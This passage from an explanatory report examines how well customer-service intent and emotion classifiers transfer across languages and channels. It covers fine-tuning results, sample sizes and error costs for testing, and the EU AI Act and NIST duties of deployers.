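The imitation calls worked about as well as real transcripts. Sentences taken straight from the documents helped less and made healthcare transcripts worse, even though they mentioned the same products and terms. Both the spoken style and the vocabulary therefore mattered.

A real company's documents might not work as well as the ones Burdisso and colleagues used, because real manuals may leave out many of the words that callers use. The researchers had no documents to go with their calls, so they extracted names and terms from real transcripts in the training data and had a language model write documents using them. Each document had to include at least 90% of the extracted terms.

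They didn't test a classifier either. In retail, adaptation removed about 3 errors per 100 words, but an intent classifier gains only if the corrected words help identify the intent. Correcting a product name might help it a great deal, while correcting "the" would not.

### Fine-tuning current language models

Larger language models can often apply a list of intents without being trained on it. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, published by the business phone company Dialpad in September 2026, shows how much this depends on the labels. It compares models before and after fine-tuning on two English classification tasks. One has 27 common customer-service intents and about 26,900 training messages. The other has 30 call outcomes, such as "voicemail success" and "status update", and about 2,600 transcripts of real calls. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three Qwen models of different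 sizes.

| Model | Intents, untuned | Intents, tuned | Call outcomes, untuned | Call outcomes, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 38.8 | 91.6 | 2.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 77.3 | 99.5 | 29.2 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.7 | 99.3 | 49.8 | 84.4 |

The largest of these models needed little adaptation to classify the common intents. It misclassified half of the call outcomes until it was given labelled calls, probably because which outcome applies when several seem to fit depends on the company's own rules. After fine-tuning, the 2B model was almost as accurate as the 9B one, so a company that labels a few thousand calls may not need a large model.

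Fine-tuning a model on one task after another can make it much worse at the earlier ones. Qwen3 8B scored 99.5% on intent classification after training on that task alone, but 25.9% after further training on question answering, summarisation and chatbot replies, in that order. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, it scored 78.6% after the same sequence. When all the weights were trained and intent classification came last, the model scored 98.9% on it, but its chatbot replies got worse.

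A company that retrains its chat classifier on calls and later on emails could lose accuracy on chats in the same way, though the study changed the task, not the channel. Training the 9B model on four tasks at once avoided most of this loss, and it scored 85.7% on call outcomes. Averaging the weights of the tuned and original models takes less computation. An average with 30% of the weight on the tuned model scored 82.2% on call outcomes and kept more of the original model's other skills.

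A company can avoid retraining a model for every change by retrieving the labelled messages most similar to a new one and including them in the prompt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this at Amazon for customer-service intents in *REIC*. They gave the same retrieved examples to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to a much smaller Mistral model fine-tuned on about 52,500 of Amazon's messages. The Mistral model's F1 was 0.57 and Claude's was 0.42.

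The small model fell behind Claude when the researchers trained it only on messages about other sellers' products and tested it on messages about Amazon's own devices and digital products. It was right 28.3% of the time, compared with 38.9% for Claude with retrieved examples and 17.0% for Claude without any. Retrieved examples can therefore help a general model with new labels straight away, while a specialised model may need retraining. Current commercial models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they would probably do better on both tests.

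### Teaching a model a new language

If a language model is very weak in the customers' language, examples of intents won't be enough. Lecorvé and colleagues at the telecom company Orange trained Qwen3 models on 446,000 examples to improve the models' Wolof. Machine translation supplied about half of the examples and more than three-quarters of the text. The rest included genuine French and Wolof sentence pairs and some English data.

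On 30 tasks that require understanding Wolof, including intent and sentiment classification, the 14B model's score rose from 0.10 to 0.36 on the same 0-to-1 scale. GPT-5 scored 0.41 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.45. The 14B model's English score also rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.56. A company could therefore come close to these commercial models in Wolof with a model run on its own computers, which matters where local rules restrict sending customer data abroad.

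The smallest model gained much less. Its Wolof score rose from 0.06 to 0.12, and its English score fell from 0.33 to 0.26. Averaging the adapted model's weights with the original's worked in the Dialpad study but was less dependable here. It raised the 14B model's Wolof score from 0.29 to 0.36 but made the 4B model worse than random guessing.

The adapted 14B model also became worse at using software tools. Its score fell from 0.70 to 0.35, mostly because it called tools unnecessarily. That wouldn't affect a classifier, but it would matter if the company also used the model to look up orders or issue refunds.

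## When should a deployer restrict the classifier to tested conditions?

A company should restrict its classifier to tested conditions when errors elsewhere could cost more than having people handle the messages. To judge this, it needs a few hundred labelled messages from each new setting and a rough estimate of what an error costs. If the labels affect a customer's rights or an agent's job, the company should keep the restriction until it has tested the classifier in the new setting, even if similar classifiers have transferred well.

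### Listing and testing the conditions

The first step is to count the messages the company receives by language, channel and kind of text, and to mark which combinations it has tested. The table gives an example for an invented company that receives 100,000 messages a month.

| Condition | Messages a month | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English chats | 70,000 | Yes |
| English phone calls | 15,000 | No |
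| English emails | 8,000 | No |
| Spanish chats | 5,000 | Only on translated English chats |
| Spanish phone calls | 1,500 | No |
| Chats mixing English and Spanish | 400 | No |
| Other languages | 100 | No |

A test counts only if it uses the same classifier version, label list and speech recogniser that the company will use. Each combination of language and channel also needs its own test. Good results on Spanish chats and English calls don't show that the classifier works on Spanish calls, because the recogniser may be worse in Spanish. A single accuracy figure for all traffic would hide the problem. If Spanish calls made up about 1.6% of traffic, and the classifier were right on 60% of them and 92% of everything else, overall accuracy would still be 91.5%.

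Next, the company draws a random sample of real messages from each untested condition. The sample should cover several weeks and keep the unclear messages that researchers often remove. Each message should come with the same earlier turns the live classifier receives. Translated English chats are a useful first check, but they can't include requests that only the new customers make.

People who speak the language and know the company's labelling rules then label the sample without seeing the classifier's answers, since they might otherwise accept a plausible wrong label. Two people should label some of the same messages. If they agree on only 90% of them, part of the classifier's measured error comes from unclear rules, and the company should fix the rules first.

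The company then compares the results with its English ones, both overall and for each class. Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on one class, as it did with anger in the Portuguese support chats that Mendonça and colleagues studied. Recall is usually the best figure for comparing each class, while precision shows how many false alarms staff would see with the new mix of messages.

If the company uses part of the sample to set a threshold or retrain the classifier, it needs fresh messages for the final test. It should also repeat the test when it replaces the recogniser, changes the labels or launches a product that customers ask about in new ways.

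### How many messages to label

The formula for a 95% interval also gives the sample size. To estimate an accuracy of about *p* to within a margin *m* either way, the company needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

If the accuracy is 90%, a margin of three points requires about 384 messages, a margin of five points requires about 138, and a margin of one point requires almost 3,500.

The formula assumes the messages are independent, so the simplest plan is to take one message from each conversation. If the company instead takes five from each, and the classifier's errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many messages, or about 690.

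The accuracy gap between two languages is harder to measure precisely than accuracy in one. With 384 English and 384 Spanish messages and accuracy near 90% in both, the gap has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, so a measured drop of three points could be due to chance.

Testing a classifier on rare classes takes far more messages. If cancellations make up 2% of traffic, a random sample of 384 messages contains about eight of them, and the company needs a sample of about 5,000 to get 100. Even with 100 cancellations, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

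Staff can check fewer messages by sampling separately from those the classifier labelled as cancellations and from the rest. Suppose it labels 150 of 10,000 Spanish messages as cancellations. Staff check all 150 and find that 120 are cancellations. They also check 1,000 of the other 9,850 and find 8 cancellations, which implies that the classifier missed about 79 in total. Recall is then 120 / (120 + 79), or about 60%.

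This takes 1,150 labels instead of 5,000, but the estimate is rough because it depends on only 8 misses. The true recall could plausibly be from 44% to 75%, which is still enough to show that the classifier misses many cancellations. Searching for words such as "cancelar" would find examples faster, but those examples would be easy for the classifier to catch, so recall would look too high.

### What the errors cost

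Suppose an error costs the company $20 on average, a person can handle a message for $1.50 without making errors, and running the classifier costs almost nothing. With an error rate of *e*, automation costs $20 × *e* per message, which is less than $1.50 if *e* is below 7.5%.

In a pilot on 400 Spanish chats, the classifier makes 24 errors, a rate of 6%. At that rate, automation costs $1.20 per message and saves 30 cents. But the 95% Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the simple formula when errors are few, runs from about 4.1% to 8.8%. Automation would save 68 cents per message at the lower end and lose 26 cents at the upper end, so the pilot doesn't show whether it would save money.

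If the true rate is 6%, the company needs about 1,200 labelled messages to bring the upper end of the interval just below 7.5%. It should choose that number in advance, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first good result makes a false pass more likely.

Labelling another 800 messages at $1.50 each would cost $1,200. At a saving of 30 cents per message, the company in the table would recover that after 4,000 messages. It receives that many Spanish chats in less than a month, but only 100 messages a month in all other languages combined. A test of the same size for those languages would take more than three years to pay for itself, so on cost alone, the company should leave those messages to people.

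The 7.5% limit also holds only if people make no errors. If they mislabel 2% of messages and each error costs as much as a classifier error, human handling costs $1.90 per message with errors included, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

An average cost per error can mislead when some errors cost much more than others. Suppose that 20 of the 24 errors in the pilot sent tracking requests to the wrong team, at $2 each, and the other 4 were missed cancellations, at $200 each. The total is $840, or $2.10 per message. Automation would then lose money at the same 6% error rate, and the company would benefit more from improving the classifier's recall on cancellations than its overall accuracy.

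### Between full use and a ban

A company can first run a silent trial, in which the classifier labels live messages but staff handle them as before, so its errors don't affect customers. The trial also reveals problems that a prepared test set might miss, such as quoted text in emails or calls that the speech recogniser cuts off. The company can use where staff send each message as a rough label, but people should check a sample, because some recorded labels won't match the message, as Affolter found at Elsevier.

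With human review, the classifier suggests a label and a person decides. Review works best if the person sees every message. If reviewers see only the messages flagged as angry, they can remove false alarms but won't see the angry messages the classifier missed.

Reviewing only the messages that the classifier labels with low confidence is cheaper, but the confidence threshold has to suit the language. The table applies the prices above to Du and colleagues' results for English and Tamil, and shows that the threshold can determine whether automation saves money.

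| Per 1,000 messages | Handled by the classifier | Errors | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, with the English threshold | 850 | 43 | $1,085 |
| Tamil, with the English threshold | 800 | 80 | $1,900 |
| Tamil, with its own threshold | 600 | 30 | $1,200 |
| Either language, people only | 0 | 0 | $1,500 |

For Tamil messages, using the English threshold costs more than having staff handle everything, while using a threshold set for Tamil costs less, even though staff then handle twice as many messages as with the English one.

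Some systems adjust their thresholds automatically. Pattnayak, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid AI for Responsive Multi-Turn Online Conversations*, describe a support system at Oracle that sends a prewritten reply when its confidence in an intent is above 0.85. At 0.5 or below, a language model searches the company's documents and writes the reply instead, and in between the system combines the two. After every 100 interactions, it updates the upper threshold using customers' ratings:

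new threshold = old threshold + λ × (share of negative ratings − share of positive ratings)

Here λ controls the size of each adjustment. The threshold rises only if negative ratings outnumber positive ones. If 30% of ratings were negative and 70% positive, the threshold would fall, and the system would send more prewritten replies. The system sets thresholds by intent, not by language, so good ratings from English speakers could also outweigh bad ones from a small group of Spanish speakers. A company using such a method would need to check the ratings for each language separately.

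Routing by language or channel is the strictest option short of a ban. The classifier handles English chats, and everything else goes to people or another system. This is easy to explain and enforce, although the language check makes errors, particularly on calls. It works well only if the alternative serves the excluded customers well.

The company could also use the classifier in a new setting only for aggregate reports, such as the monthly share of upset customers. No single error then affects a customer, but the errors may not cancel out. Suppose 10% of English speakers and 10% of Spanish speakers are upset, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the calm customers in each group. If it detects 90% of the upset English speakers but only 60% of the upset Spanish speakers, the report will show 13.5% of English speakers and 10.5% of Spanish speakers as upset. Managers might conclude that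 Spanish speakers are happier and move staff away from them. Trends within one language are safer to report, as long as the classifier, the channel and the customers stay much the same.

### When errors fall on customers and agents

The cost rule suits low-stakes routing. If a parcel query goes to the billing team, someone transfers it, and the company can estimate what the delay costs. The rule is much less suitable when a label decides whether a customer gets a refund, when a contract ends or whether the company records a complaint. Errors in these decisions mostly harm the customer, who may never learn that a classifier was involved.

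For such decisions, the company can let the classifier speed up a request but leave any refusal to a person. This prevents the worst errors but not all harm. If the classifier moves cancellations to the front of the queue and misses more of them in Spanish than in English, Spanish speakers will wait longer than they would have without it.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with some exceptions.

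Agents face a different problem when managers use the labels to compare them. Suppose one agent takes calls in English and another in Spanish, and each handles 100 customers, 5 of whom are upset. The classifier catches 90% of upset customers in both languages, but wrongly flags 5% of calm customers in English and 12% in Spanish. The English agent would appear to have about 9 upset customers and the Spanish agent about 16. If bonuses depend on that number, the Spanish agent loses money because the classifier makes more mistakes in Spanish. Including more calls would make the ranking look more reliable but would not correct this unfairness.

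### Restrict first, or deploy and monitor?

One position is that a company should block the classifier from every condition it has not tested. The main argument is that performance can drop by a very large amount without warning, as mBERT's did on Thai parcel queries. Measures that need no labeled data, such as the classifier's confidence, may not reveal such drops.

Others favor deploying the classifier widely and monitoring the results. They can point out that current multilingual models often lose little performance, as with Gemma 3 1B on Chinese parcel queries. Exclusion also harms some customers. A Spanish speaker who waits two days for a bilingual agent may get worse service than one whose message has a 6% chance of going to the wrong team first.

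The cost rule can include that wait. If the delay costs the customer or the company another $1 per message, the total cost of human handling is $2.50, and automation is worthwhile below an error rate of 12.5%. The pilot with 24 errors in 400 is then enough to justify automation, because even the upper end of its interval, 8.8%, is below that limit. The two sides may therefore agree about the classifier's accuracy but disagree about how much it costs to have people handle the messages instead.

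Launching with no test at all is hard to justify, because a very small sample reveals the worst failures. If the classifier gets 20 of 50 messages wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 28% to 54%, far above either limit. At $1.50 a message, that check costs $75. If a company can't run the check in Burmese because nobody there can read the messages, it also can't notice when the classifier fails in Burmese after launch.

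For low-stakes routing with a current multilingual model, a deployer can reasonably check 50 messages before launch and then label another random sample each week until the total reaches several hundred. Fifty messages are too few to rule out a moderate drop in performance, and they would include only about one example of a class that makes up 2% of traffic. If missing that class would have serious consequences, or if the label affects someone's rights or job, the deployer should label the full several hundred before launch.

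### What model cards and NIST ask for

A company that buys its classifier needs to know what the developer tested. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a standard format for this, a short document called a model card. The card describes a model's intended uses, the uses the model isn't suitable for and the data used to test it. It also breaks the test results down by relevant factors, such as groups of people or recording equipment, and by combinations of these factors.

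For a customer-service classifier, a useful model card would give the recall for each intent on English chats and state that nobody had tested the model on phone calls. A list of "supported languages" isn't enough, because a model can accept Thai text and still mislabel most of it. Even a good card covers only the developer's tests and labels, so the company still has to test the classifier with its own labels.

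NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and covers both developers and deployers. It recommends that organisations demonstrate a system's performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, and document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. It also recommends having a way to override or switch off a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. The framework sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, so each company has to choose its own limits, for example with the cost rule.

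### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding and distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Most of its duties on accuracy cover only high-risk systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. That list includes emotion recognition and the evaluation of workers, but not sorting customer messages by intent.

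For high-risk systems, Articles 13 and 15 require the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Deployers who control the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. If the instructions limit the system to English calls, a company that uses it on Spanish calls is not following them.

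These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It left the text of Articles 13, 15 and 26 unchanged. The dates that matter most for customer service are:

| Date | What applies from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on emotion recognition at work |
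| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is used on them |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |

The second date has not changed, as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A system on the market before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. A company that later retrains such a system for new languages should check whether the change counts as significant.

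A deployer can also become a provider by putting an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The 2026 amendments then require the original provider to help, including by explaining known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Sellers have another reason to write such exclusions. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* says the European Commission, in draft guidance, expects providers of multi-purpose systems to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts if they want to avoid the stricter duties. A company that buys a chat classifier and uses it to rate agents could therefore have to meet a provider's duties without the seller's help.

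Two of the amended rules apply more widely. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take steps to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level of understanding. These steps could include teaching customer-service staff which languages and channels the company has tested.

Companies may also process sensitive personal data, such as callers' ethnic origin, to look for bias in a system, but only if this is strictly necessary, other data would not be enough, and they meet strict conditions on security and deletion. A company might need this rule to check whether its phone classifier fails more often for one ethnic group. The amendment doesn't require companies outside the high-risk category to look for such bias.

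### Inferring emotion from voice and from text

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which include a person's voice and facial expressions. The words in a chat or email are not biometric data, so the definition does not cover a system that uses only text. The table shows how this affects a company in the EU.

| | From voice | From written text |
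| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' emotions | High-risk, and the company must inform customers | Outside the emotion recognition rules |
| Agents' emotions | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Outside the ban, but possibly high-risk if used to evaluate agents |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a call-centre system that judges customers' satisfaction from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices. The system is high-risk even if the company uses the results only for aggregate statistics or to pass angry callers to a person. Calling the label an "angry attitude" instead of an emotion doesn't change this.

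The Commission's reasons for concern include the limited generalisability of these systems and differences in how people express emotions across cultures and situations. The same concerns apply to emotion labels from text, but the legal definition depends on the kind of data a system uses, not on how well it works. The rules therefore cover an accurate voice system but not a text classifier, even one that misses every angry Portuguese customer.

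A classifier that receives only the transcript of a call seems to belong with text, because it works from words, but none of the draft's examples of emotion recognition covers it. Adding the caller's pitch or volume as an input would bring it much closer to the call-centre example. A system that uses a caller's tone to predict that they are about to leave might also be high-risk, because the definition includes intentions. The draft's section on sorting people into categories treats typing patterns as biometric data, so inferring annoyance from how someone types is legally riskier than inferring it from what they write.

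The rules for agents' voices are stricter. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists call centres' use of webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions as an example of a banned use. Tracking customers' emotions by voice is not banned if the system doesn't also track employees' emotions, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *New EU AI Act guidelines*. A call recording contains both voices, so the company has to separate them before the analysis.

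The law firm CMS notes in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* that the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text. However, the European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding. Its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that authoritative interpretation is reserved for the EU's Court of Justice.

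A classifier that uses text instead of voice can still be high-risk when applied to agents, because Annex III lists worker evaluation separately. Under the draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences how a company evaluates workers, even when a manager formally makes the decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) adds that automatic ratings of workers' output could be covered, while tools that support workers' performance are not. A text classifier that suggests a calmer reply to an agent would probably not be high-risk, but it could be if managers used its labels to decide who gets a bonus.
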